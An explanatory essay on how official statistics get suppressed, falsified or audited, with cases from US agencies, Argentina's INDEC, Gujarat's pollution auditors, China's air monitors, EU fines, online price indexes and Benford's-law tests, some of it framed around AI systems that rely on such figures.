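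Some figures have disappeared. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped the BLS from collecting October's household survey, so for the first time in its history it published no unemployment rate for a month. It also could not publish monthly inflation rates for October and November. The agency had already reduced the sample of prices behind the CPI and dropped about 350 producer-price indexes because it lacked resources. The head of the American Statistical Association told Straight Arrow that by May 2026 the agency had lost a fifth of its staff in sixteen months and a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009. The decline in funding began well before Trump's second term, under governments of both parties, so it is poor evidence of a plan to hide bad news, but an AI system that needs October's unemployment rate lacks it whatever the motive.

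Officials have also held back analysis. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Administration Is Laying the Groundwork for a Full Takeover* (2025) cites a Politico report that in June 2025 officials delayed a government forecast of a growing farm trade deficit, then released it without the usual written explanation, because they disliked its contents. They still published the figures, so a system that reads only a table of numbers would have detected only the delay.

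### Two orders at the Commerce Department

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis belong to the Commerce Department, which issued two orders in 2026 that bear on their independence. The first, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June and concerns how the two agencies protect privacy. Suppose seven people in a small town receive a certain benefit, and publishing the exact number might help someone identify them. A statistician can

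- add a random amount and publish 6 or 9, which the order calls noise infusion;
- publish a range such as "5 to 9", or round the number to 10, which it calls coarsening;
- leave the cell blank, which it calls suppression.

The order bans noise infusion, makes coarsening (publishing ranges or rounded numbers) the preferred method, and allows suppression as a last resort. This is defensible because if a town's true count is 7, "5 to 9" is correct and a noisy count of 9 is not. But noise can give more accurate totals, because random errors tend to cancel out. Across 100 such towns, whose true total is 700, independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 typically puts the total off by about 20. Rounding each 7 to 10 puts it off by 300.

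A department made this choice for agencies that are supposed to choose their own methods under the Trust Regulation, although the choice does not obviously favour any political result. Data Foundation, a data policy organisation, sees the order as both a directive on method and a policy choice about acceptable risk. The order has already affected publication. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by APDU, an association of public data users, reports an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, a major source of local statistics.

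The second order, issued on 19 August without an announcement, revised the department's scientific integrity policy. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* compared the new policy with the January 2025 version, which required the department to ensure that nobody suppressed, delayed or altered findings for political purposes and listed protection from "inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The new policy contains neither provision. The newsletter Platypus Economics counted ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" and four of "political interference" in the old text and none of either in the new.

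The newsletter goes too far in concluding that the White House can now direct officials to "kill uncomfortable numbers". The new policy, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), still prohibits falsification, defined to include changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. The ban covers political appointees, and an official who divided a growth rate by three would violate it. The policy also leaves the 2018 statute in force, and with it the Trust Regulation, which requires the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to be free from undue influence and to keep to their published calendars.

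The revision matters more for work outside that calendar, such as a one-off study that a minister would like to suppress. It also matters for the department's other bodies, such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which produces weather data. That agency is not one of the sixteen agencies and units under the Trust Regulation, so it lost the department's ban and does not have the regulation's protection.

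Enforcement also became weaker. Platypus Economics explains that under the old policy, a full-time career official with scientific credentials oversaw integrity, and the department published an annual report on complaints. Now the secretary may appoint any senior employee to the role, and that officer reports to the deputy secretary, who is a political appointee. In units without their own procedures, the officer decides whether to investigate a complaint, picks the five investigators and makes the final determination. Units with their own procedures send the officer confidential reports twice a year. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general, which is a useful exception, but the officer still handles complaints about pressure from lower-ranking staff.

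On 18 August, the day before the revision, the Census Bureau issued an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens. According to Platypus Economics, it claimed that 24,000 non-citizens had voted fraudulently in 2020 but did not describe its methods. NPR traced the team behind it to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who directed the bureau under President Joe Biden, said career experts had no part in the report and called its publication an example of inappropriate influence. The Trust Regulation still required agencies to document their methods, so the report is hard to reconcile with it. The department and the bureau did not answer NPR's questions.

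The report is the best evidence so far of political influence over a US statistical agency's publication. It came out after the former officials gave their assurances in May, and from a different agency than the one most of them were discussing. But it was a new publication, and it altered none of the regular series an AI system would be likely to use. In November 2026 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration's budget cuts, argued in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that recent actions "suggest an effort to politicize" federal statistics, a more cautious charge than falsification.

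### The complaint about revisions

The White House has a case against the BLS even if there was no fraud. Its spokeswoman Taylor Rogers complained to Straight Arrow of "notoriously unreliable data" and "massive revisions". The August 2025 revisions were large by historical standards, and anyone who acted on the first estimates for May and June relied on figures that were too high.

Revisions arise because some employers answer the survey late. Suppose a country has 150 million jobs, 60 per cent of them in firms that answer on time. Those firms have grown by 0.10 per cent. If statisticians assume that the rest did the same, they report 150,000 new jobs. The late firms, many of them small and struggling, turn out to have shrunk by 0.05 per cent. The corrected figure is

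90 million × 0.0010 − 60 million × 0.0005 = 60,000,

so the agency takes 90,000 jobs off its first estimate. Nobody has manipulated anything. Revisions of this kind tend to be largest when the economy turns, which is also when a government least wants to see them.

Stephen Miran, then Trump's chief economic adviser, said the BLS should "get those revision numbers down" and suggested publishing up to two weeks later so that more firms could reply. Waiting longer for a better first estimate could be reasonable. But the size of revisions is a poor target, because the easiest way for an agency to shrink them is to leave its mistakes uncorrected. More funding to chase late replies or enlarge the sample would address the cause of the revisions. The administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by $56 million for 2026.

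### Accuracy without independence

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a more fundamental objection in August 2025, when he told staff of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis that "independence is nonsense" and that accuracy "is the only word that matters", according to a recording that Government Executive obtained. He is right that independence is only a means to accuracy. An autonomous agency that keeps using an obsolete method can be wrong for years, and an accurate figure from a ministry would be better than its figure.

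Only people with the underlying records can see the gap R − T between the reported and true values. Everyone else has to judge the figure partly by how the agency produced it and who could have interfered. If a minister can dismiss the statistician for an unfavorable result, the statistician's assurance that the result is accurate carries little weight, even when it is true.

An elected government could also fairly object that legal independence gives unelected statisticians too much power over what the public debates. Some of their decisions depend partly on values, such as whether to count people who have given up looking for work as unemployed, or whether to measure poverty by income or by what people can afford to buy. The Trust Regulation lets agencies decide which statistics to publish and what they contain, and only requires them to consult their departments and other users. The objection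 becomes stronger as AI systems rely more on these statistics.

### Choosing a definition and choosing a result

A government can influence how a statistic is defined without influencing the result, provided that it decides before the results are known. Suppose three equally defensible measures of inflation have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A minister who picks one measure in advance gains nothing on average. If he instead waits for all three results and publishes the lowest, he will understate inflation by about 0.42 points on average, even though each figure is honestly calculated. This is because the lowest of three such errors is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean.

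The same test applies to the American proposals. A government may defend in public a rule that every jobs report will appear two weeks later, starting next year, because that is a choice of definition and timing, whereas holding back one report after seeing it is a choice of result. The ban on noise infusion is closer to the first kind, since it applies to all of the two agencies' statistics, though the department overrode the experts who should have advised on it. Argentina's postponement of new basket weights, the subject of the dispute that preceded Marco Lavagna's resignation, belongs with the second kind because the government could predict which way the new index would move.

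Elected politicians could decide what a statistic should measure and how much risk to privacy is acceptable, while the agency chose the method, applied it and published the results on a date set in advance. When a definition changes, the agency could publish the old and new series side by side for a year or two. Developers of an AI system could then keep the old definition as its target until they had examined the new one. Without the overlap, a change of definition would look like a sudden real-world change in the system's data.

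### Permission to publish

Bangladesh removed ministerial approval of its official statistics in 2026. Ministers can no longer block an unwelcome figure by refusing to sign it, which is the simplest way to control results. However, a minister who influences the agency's appointments or budget can still put pressure on it. Too little time has passed to compare the country's figures before and after the reform.

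Estonia already had the protections of EU membership when its CPI came out late, and the government denied pressuring the statistics office. The denial may well be true, since software failures and slow data suppliers also cause delays. Outsiders can tell from a release calendar that a figure is late, but to learn why, they need an explanation from the agency and some reason to believe it.

When a minister must approve each release, outsiders can't be sure that a figure is late, because none is due until the minister signs. A published release calendar lets them see a delay on the first day. It also lets developers instruct an AI system to treat an overdue figure as missing and alert a person instead of reusing last month's value.

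### Evidence across countries

The evidence that independence laws by themselves improve data is weak. Countries that pass them often already have free newspapers, working courts and competent civil servants, and any of these could explain better statistics. Martínez's study of night-time light is the closest to a test, but it compares political systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of a law that protects an agency's head.

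In individual countries, too, legal independence and reliable statistics do not always go together. Argentina's INDEC lacked legal autonomy both when it falsified inflation figures under one government and when it published embarrassing figures under another. In the United States, the president could dismiss the labour statistics commissioner, yet Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the federal statistical system as the "global gold standard", while noting that staff cuts could lower its international ranking.

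These cases suggest that good statistics can survive without strong legal protection as long as governments choose not to interfere, and that the law matters mainly when a government wants to interfere. Such moments are rare, so the law's effect is hard to measure. A better test would use countries that adopted independence laws in different years and check whether their official growth figures moved closer to satellite readings after each reform, compared with countries that had not yet adopted such a law. Even this test might not separate the effect of the law from that of a new government, because reforms often follow an election, as the rebuilding of INDEC did.

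Groshen and her co-authors studied the rise in uncertainty about economic policy after McEntarfer's dismissal and estimated that preserving confidence in official statistics yields about $25 for every $1 of the BLS's budget. Groshen once ran the BLS, and the ratio depends heavily on how one values uncertainty, so the figure is best read as a claim that the benefit is large. The share of American adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57 per cent in June 2025 to 52 per cent in September. McEntarfer was dismissed between the two surveys, but they cannot show that her dismissal caused the decline.

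Moving a figure to an international body would take it out of the control of one country's ministers, but governments can put pressure on international bodies too, as the World Bank's altered *Doing Business* ranking shows. Groshen also warns that people who distrust an agency stop answering its surveys. Response rates had already been falling for years before 2025, partly for other reasons. Missing replies make the first estimate less reliable and the next revision larger.

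## Audits, and who appoints and pays the auditor

Independence laws try to stop ministers from interfering with the people who compute a figure, and an audit is a check of those people's work by someone else. An audit helps only if the auditor has reason to report what she finds. In an experiment in western India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

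### What an audit can check

An auditor can check a statistic at four stages.

| Stage | What the auditor does | An error this would find |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Compares a sample of entries with invoices, bank statements or a fresh measurement | Greece's accounting office reported far less accrued interest than its own debt division had calculated |
| Method | Compares what the measurer did with its published definition | Facebook presented a count of accounts as a count of people |
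| Computation | Repeats the calculation from the stored data | An official divides the final inflation rate by three |
| Publication | Compares the release with the computed result and the calendar | A bad month appears late, or a component series disappears |

Sampling works well against widespread falsification. If 1 per cent of the records are false and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

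1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If someone alters only the total and leaves the records genuine, an auditor can detect the change by recalculating the total, but not by sampling records. Records can also agree with one another and all be false, as Eurostat discovered when it accepted certified hospital debts from the Greek health ministry. To detect that, the auditor has to measure something herself.

All these checks compare the reported value R with the true value T, so they do not detect T − V, the error that remains when a poor proxy is computed honestly. An auditor of Argentina's price index in 2026 could have confirmed every price and pointed out that the weights were old. But the auditor could not have determined from any record whether the index should follow the average household or the poorest ones, because that depends on what the index is for.

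### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, took air and water readings, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The court's safeguards allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports and barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

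The safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

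- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. They did not announce their visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

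To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

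Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of factories with readings for particles from boiler chimneys between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the particle limit, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent of all the factories exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 under the new one.

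Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories that had not hired it than at those that had. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's behaviour explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison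 group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Because the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. There is also a good reason to expect the parts to work better together. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

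p × L > g + h,

where p is the chance of a repeat check, L the loss if it exposes a false report, g the bribe for a favourable report, and h the future business that honesty would cost. Suppose p is 0.2, g is 10,000 rupees and h is 24,000. The loss must then exceed 170,000 rupees to keep the auditor honest. Random assignment removes h, which lowers the threshold to 50,000. Without repeat checks p is close to zero, and even a severe penalty on paper deters nobody.

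Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They caution that these estimates depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that a two-year test may be too short, because the people who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### China's air-quality monitors

China's city leaders have had environmental targets since 2005, and for years their own environmental bureaus sent the pollution readings to the central government without outside validation. Researchers had noticed suspicious irregularities in the data around the official threshold for a clean day, but these irregularities could not show whether officials also falsified readings far from the threshold.

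From 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent hourly readings to Beijing and the public. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, did not change. If PM10 readings jumped in city after city on the day a station joined the network, that would point to a change in reporting, since real pollution and weather would not keep shifting on those particular days.

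Greenstone, He and colleagues looked for such jumps at 654 stations in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after automation, or 35 per cent of the post-automation average, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Cities could switch early and so might have picked a convenient date, but the increase was even larger in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline.

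Officials falsified mainly PM10 readings, because PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90 per cent of the time and they gained little by lowering other readings. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. In an earlier version of the work, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump for each city and found clear under-reporting in 33 of 74. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

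Residents had apparently relied on the false readings. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. Publicity about pollution increased at the same time, so better data may not explain the whole rise.

Automation made it harder to alter a reading after the instrument had produced it, but local bureaus still ran the stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low. An auditor who compared the published data with the instrument's log would have missed this tampering, because the two would have matched.

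In 2016 the central government contracted six private firms to run nearly 1,500 air-monitoring stations. It chose the firms by tender and paid them itself, much as the Gujarat researchers had paid auditors from a central pool. A city could no longer hire or pay the firm that ran these stations, but it could still offer that firm other work, such as running the city's additional monitoring stations.

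Fisman and colleagues examined pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave the firm running its national stations a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution while satellite readings stayed the same, and local officials acted against fewer polluters near them. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in cities with such contracts.

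There may be more innocent explanations. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, points out that a city might find it convenient to use one firm for all its stations, and that a firm seems to have little reason to risk a national contract for a modest local one. Satellite readings averaged over 10 kilometres could also miss pollution that officials had moved a short distance from a station. The station's reading would then be accurate, and the error would lie in T − V, because people elsewhere in the city would breathe air no cleaner than before. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) concludes that China's monitors cover too little ground to prevent officials from moving pollution in this way.

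Yang also describes a proven case of tampering in the city of Linfen. In 2018, people there blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors, pointed electric fans at the samplers and switched equipment off at night, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the monitoring firm, one of the six that the central government had chosen. A court sentenced the former director of the environmental bureau to two years in prison. The case shows that a centrally paid monitor can collude with a city, but not how often this happens. Yang argues reasonably that the reform still helped, because local officials, who could once tamper without giving anything up, now had to give up a contract.

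An auditor also has to check for missing readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tests whether local governments in the United States skip measurements when they expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Its average would be too low even if every reading were accurate. An auditor would have to compare the gaps in the data with the pollution forecasts to find the problem.

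### The fines for Valencia and Salzburg

Eurostat's visits to Greece before 2010 failed partly because its inspectors could not demand the records behind a government's figures. In 2010 the EU allowed inspectors who saw significant risks to examine the accounts of public bodies at every level of government. A regulation in force since December 2011 added fines for governments that misreport their deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. The European Commission investigates and recommends a fine, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides whether to impose it. The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of the country's GDP (European Commission, 2015).

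Spain was the first country fined under this regulation for misreporting data. The region of Valencia had supplied faulty accounts for years, which led Spain to understate its national deficit by about $2 billion in March 2012. Spain soon corrected the figure, but it had ignored years of warnings from its own auditors, Courthouse News reported. The Council of the European Union (2015) fined it €18.93 million for "manipulation", although the Commission's proposed text, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2015)209* (2015), attributes the misreporting to serious negligence. Spain asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the fine, and lost.

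In the Austrian state of Salzburg, officials concealed bank accounts, assets and the borrowing that financed them. One woman's speculative deals cost the state €500 million in losses and tax arrears, according to Daily Sabah's *Austria's Salzburg to pay EU $31M in fines over finance scandal* (2018). Correcting the accounts added €1.19 billion to Austria's reported debt for 2012. The Council fined Austria €26.82 million for passing Salzburg's false data to Eurostat, according to Agence Europe's *Formal adoption of €26.82 million fine for neglecting budgetary statistics* (2018). Here too, Salzburg had disregarded its auditors' recommendations, in this case those of Austria's Court of Audit, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the case. Austrian statistical authorities also knew of possible misreporting at least ten months before Eurostat did.

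The fines came to about 1 per cent of the amount Spain had misreported and about 2 per cent of the amount missing from Austria's debt for 2012. Spain's economy produces roughly €1 trillion a year, so the Council could have fined it up to about €2 billion. There is a case for leniency towards negligence, because Spain corrected its own errors and a heavy fine might discourage other countries from doing the same. But a fine of 1 or 2 per cent of the misreported amount would do little to deter a finance ministry that wanted to hide a large deficit. Both cases began with a regional government, so neither shows whether ministers would punish another member state's government for falsifying its national accounts.

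### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company selects and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not serve for more than ten years in a row or sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises, and must publish the report.

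The first reports came out in late 2024 and included negative conclusions, so payment by the platforms did not stop the auditors from reaching any. But auditors in Gujarat also reported some violations while greatly understating how common they were. They reported particle violations at 7 per cent of factories, when the true share was 59 per cent. Without independent repeat audits of the platforms, nobody can say how many problems their auditors have missed.

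Like the original scheme in Gujarat, the Act lets the audited company choose and pay the auditor, and relies on professional rules and time limits. The platforms' auditors have two advantages over those in Gujarat: their reports are public, and large audit firms have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with few auditors, but think recent American experience shows it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

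The EU could adopt parts of the Gujarat system fairly easily. The Commission already charges the largest platforms an annual fee to fund its supervision of them, and a change in the law could let it collect audit fees in the same way and distribute them to auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can audit a company of Google's size and a new auditor needs time to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

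An auditor under the Act checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks of its service and keeping a searchable library of advertisements. A platform could pass even a well-designed audit without anyone checking whether the score its ranking software maximises reflects what users value.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for platforms' internal data on risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track public posts, a few months after the Act began to apply in full.

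The Commission has enforced these access rules. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches. Two limited outside scrutiny, because X had an inadequate advertising library and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The third concerned its paid blue checkmarks. The Commission had published preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so it did not need the audits to build its case.

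Researchers do not depend on a platform for fees, and they can ask questions that auditors are not required to answer. But they need its data, and Facebook once gave researchers a dataset that omitted half its American users. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check whether such a dataset was complete.

### Checking an AI system's target

In the finance ministry's hypothetical case, an auditor would have to trace the inflation figure from the shops to the value the AI system received. The developer would need to keep a dated copy of every value, along with the weights and code in use at the time. Otherwise a later revision could hide what the system had been optimising. The auditor would also need a list of the prices that collectors should have recorded, so she could examine the missing ones.

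Her most useful check would be to send her own collectors to some of the same shops, unannounced and on the same day. Suppose they repeat 200 prices, and honest differences between the two sets of collectors average zero with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The average difference would then have a standard error of

5 / √200 ≈ 0.35 percentage points.

The auditor would probably notice if the agency's prices were typically 1 per cent too low. She could do so by checking a small fraction of the prices in a national index, provided the agency did not know in advance which shops she would visit.

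The agency, the ministry and the AI developer could all gain from a favourable figure, so none of them should choose or pay the auditor. Someone else could pick an auditor at random from a qualified list and pay a fixed fee from a common pool. The Chinese evidence suggests that the auditor and her firm should also accept no other work from the three during the audit or for some years afterwards.

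The auditor's findings would need to have consequences, since Spain and Salzburg both ignored their auditors for years. The developer could agree in advance that the system will stop using the figure as its target if the auditor finds a discrepancy above a fixed size. This would work better than leaving the decision to a ministry that had just seen a favorable figure.

It is harder to say who should run the pool. In Gujarat, a state regulator and outside researchers oversaw the factories and wanted accurate readings. China's central government also wanted accurate information about its cities. A national government that manipulates its own inflation figure has no such overseer at home. Parliament, a court or an international body could appoint the auditor instead, but the experiments in India and the reforms in China tested none of these arrangements.

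## Measuring the same thing from several independent sources

When a government falsifies its own figures, it may be hard to find anyone in the country who can appoint an honest auditor. But shop prices are public, so anyone can record them. Alberto Cavallo recorded Argentine prices from the United States, without access to INDEC's records or permission from its director.

### Supermarket prices in five countries

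Between October 2007 and March 2011, Cavallo's software collected prices every day from supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The code behind a shop's web page marks prices the same way each day, so the software could find each product's price and store it with the product's identification number. Cavallo tracked an average of about 20,000 products per retailer. He combined their price changes much as a statistical agency would, using the weights in each country's official CPI, except in Venezuela, where he could not match products to official categories and so weighted every price change equally. He compared the results with the official indexes for food, drinks and household goods.

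The table shows average annual inflation by each method. The correlation measures how closely the two annual rates rose and fell together, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Country | Online | Official | Correlation | Share of the CPI covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.7% | 5.9% | 0.09 | 28% |
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.97 | 31% |
| Colombia | 4.9% | 3.7% | 0.89 | 28% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% | −0.08 | not available |
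| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 49% |

In Argentina, the average inflation rate calculated from online prices was 2.4 times the official one. Over the whole period, online prices rose by more than 100 per cent, nearly three times the official 35 per cent. In the other four countries, the two average rates differed by less than two percentage points.

The results from those four countries make the Argentine gap persuasive. If online shops raised prices faster than ordinary ones, or if daily collection exaggerated inflation, the method should also have given too high a rate in Chile and Brazil. Any fault in the method would have to be specific to Argentina, and Cavallo looked for one. A second Argentine supermarket, a small online-only business with richer customers, also showed inflation far above the official rate. In January 2009 he compared some of the main supermarket's online prices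 with those in its shops and found similar inflation. If the official index had been right about prices in the shops, the chain's online customers would have been paying over 60 per cent more than its in-store customers by 2011.

He also built an index from only the product whose price rose most slowly in each narrow category, 893 products in all. No statistician could have known in advance which products these would be, yet the index's annual inflation was still often twice the official rate. Dropping tomatoes from the basket could therefore explain only part of the gap.

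A developer who checked only whether Argentina's official and online inflation series moved together would have missed the falsification. The official rate followed the online one much more closely than in Brazil or Venezuela, because INDEC apparently reported lower inflation but kept its ups and downs.

### What web prices miss

Supermarket websites cover less than half of the basket in all these countries. Cavallo and Bertolotto note in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (2016) that rents, medical procedures and education are hard to find online. The method would have been little help in Argentina's 2026 dispute, which was largely about electricity, gas and bus fares.

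Each index also relied on one retailer in one city. The Brazilian supermarket had 15 per cent of the market and tended to raise many prices at once every few months, which may be why its annual inflation matched the official rate on average but did not follow the same swings. Cavallo's software treated a relaunched product as a new one, so if a manufacturer replaced a carton of milk with a more expensive one under a new identification number, the index missed the price increase. This error would make online inflation too low, so it cannot explain the Argentine gap.

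The method exposes large falsifications more easily than small ones. In Brazil and Colombia, where Cavallo found no sign of manipulation, the averages still differed by more than one percentage point, so an agency there could probably have understated inflation by a point without being detected. Cavallo and Bertolotto cite later studies that found similar matches in countries including China, Germany, Japan and the United States, though Cavallo co-wrote much of that work.

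### Leading digits

Benford's law lets outsiders examine a set of figures when they have no second measurement. In many collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit j is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/j).

In many real-world data sets, about 30.1 per cent of the numbers begin with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2 and only 4.6 per cent with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938.

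In *Look out for No. 1*, Harford (2011) uses an imaginary country's GDP to show how steady growth produces these proportions. The economy has to double to get from 1 billion to 2 billion, but needs to grow by only about a tenth to get from 9 billion to 10 billion. At 5 per cent growth a year, the first step takes 14.2 years, the last takes 2.2, and growing from 1 billion to 10 billion takes 47.2. GDP therefore begins with a 1 for 14.2 of the 47.2 years, or 30 per cent of the time.

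People who invent or adjust numbers tend to disturb the pattern that Benford's Law predicts. Harford gives the example of a manager who needs receipts only for expenses above £20 and so claims many of £18 and £19, which produces too many amounts that start with 1. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) credits the economist Hal Varian with first proposing, in 1972, that the law be used to detect fraud in figures submitted for public planning.

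Miranda Zanetti, Delbianco and Tohmé (2019), in *Tampering with inflation data*, applied the test to Argentine inflation. The official series for 2006 to 2015 failed, while an independent series for the same years passed, as did the official series for 1943 to 2006 and series from other countries. They also simulated rounded price levels and changes of base year, and neither made the inflation rates fail. They concluded that officials had tampered with the data for a decade.

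Their result fits everything else known about INDEC, but it is hard to square with Cavallo's suspicion that officials divided inflation by three. Multiplying every number by the same factor leaves Benford's proportions unchanged, so if the independent series passed the test, the official series should have passed too. Either officials did more than divide by three, or something else made the series fail. It may have been too steady, since the official monthly rate for supermarket goods varied only about half as much as the online rate. If a country's monthly inflation always lies between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, none of its figures begins with a 1, whether or not anyone has falsified them.

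### Greece, and the false alarms

In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues tested the data behind the EU's deficit rules and found that Greece's deviated most from Benford's law among the euro countries. Harford adds that Greek figures were especially odd in 2000, just before the country joined the euro. But the study appeared after Greece's revisions had made headlines, so the match with a known case doesn't show that the test would have found an unknown one. Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had abnormal data, but the test cannot show whether any of them cheated. Spain's data passed the test even though Valencia's accounts were faulty.

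In a follow-up, *Deficit versus social statistics*, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2014) compared deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. The deficit data deviated more in 26 of the 27 EU states. Rauch and colleagues interpret this as evidence of widespread misreporting. But since nearly every country shows the same difference, it may instead arise because a deficit is the gap between two large totals, which need not follow the same pattern as a count of payments.

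Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do countries falsify economic data strategically?*, pooled quarterly records of countries' trade and capital flows from 1989 to 2007. The full set followed Benford's law. Data from countries with fixed exchange rates, or with large debts to foreigners, did not, and these countries had the most to lose if investors lost confidence. Pooling gave the test enough data but hid individual countries' results, so Michalski and Stoltz say they cannot tell which country gave false information, or when.

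They also report that in an earlier study GDP figures for Finland and Japan failed the test, although the IMF rates both countries' data highly. A sudden break in a series can cause such a failure. In *The Political Economy of Numbers* (2007), Nye and Moul found that GDP figures for rich countries conformed to Benford's law and some for developing countries did not, but also that routine conversions of the data could distort the results. Rounding can also cause false alarms. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) offers a version of the test for customs data that raises fewer of them but misses slightly more fraud.

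The usual digit test can miss substantial manipulation in small datasets and flag trivial irregularities in very large ones. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Cano-Rodríguez (2025) calculates how much of an otherwise normal dataset someone would have to replace with evenly spread digits before the test would typically raise an alarm. The share is about 39 per cent for 100 numbers, 4.3 per cent for 10,000, and 0.43 per cent for a million. Ten years of monthly inflation figures make only 120 numbers, so the test could miss extensive changes to them, while a huge customs database will fail because of minor irregularities. Cano-Rodríguez suggests reporting the estimated share of replaced numbers alongside the pass or fail.

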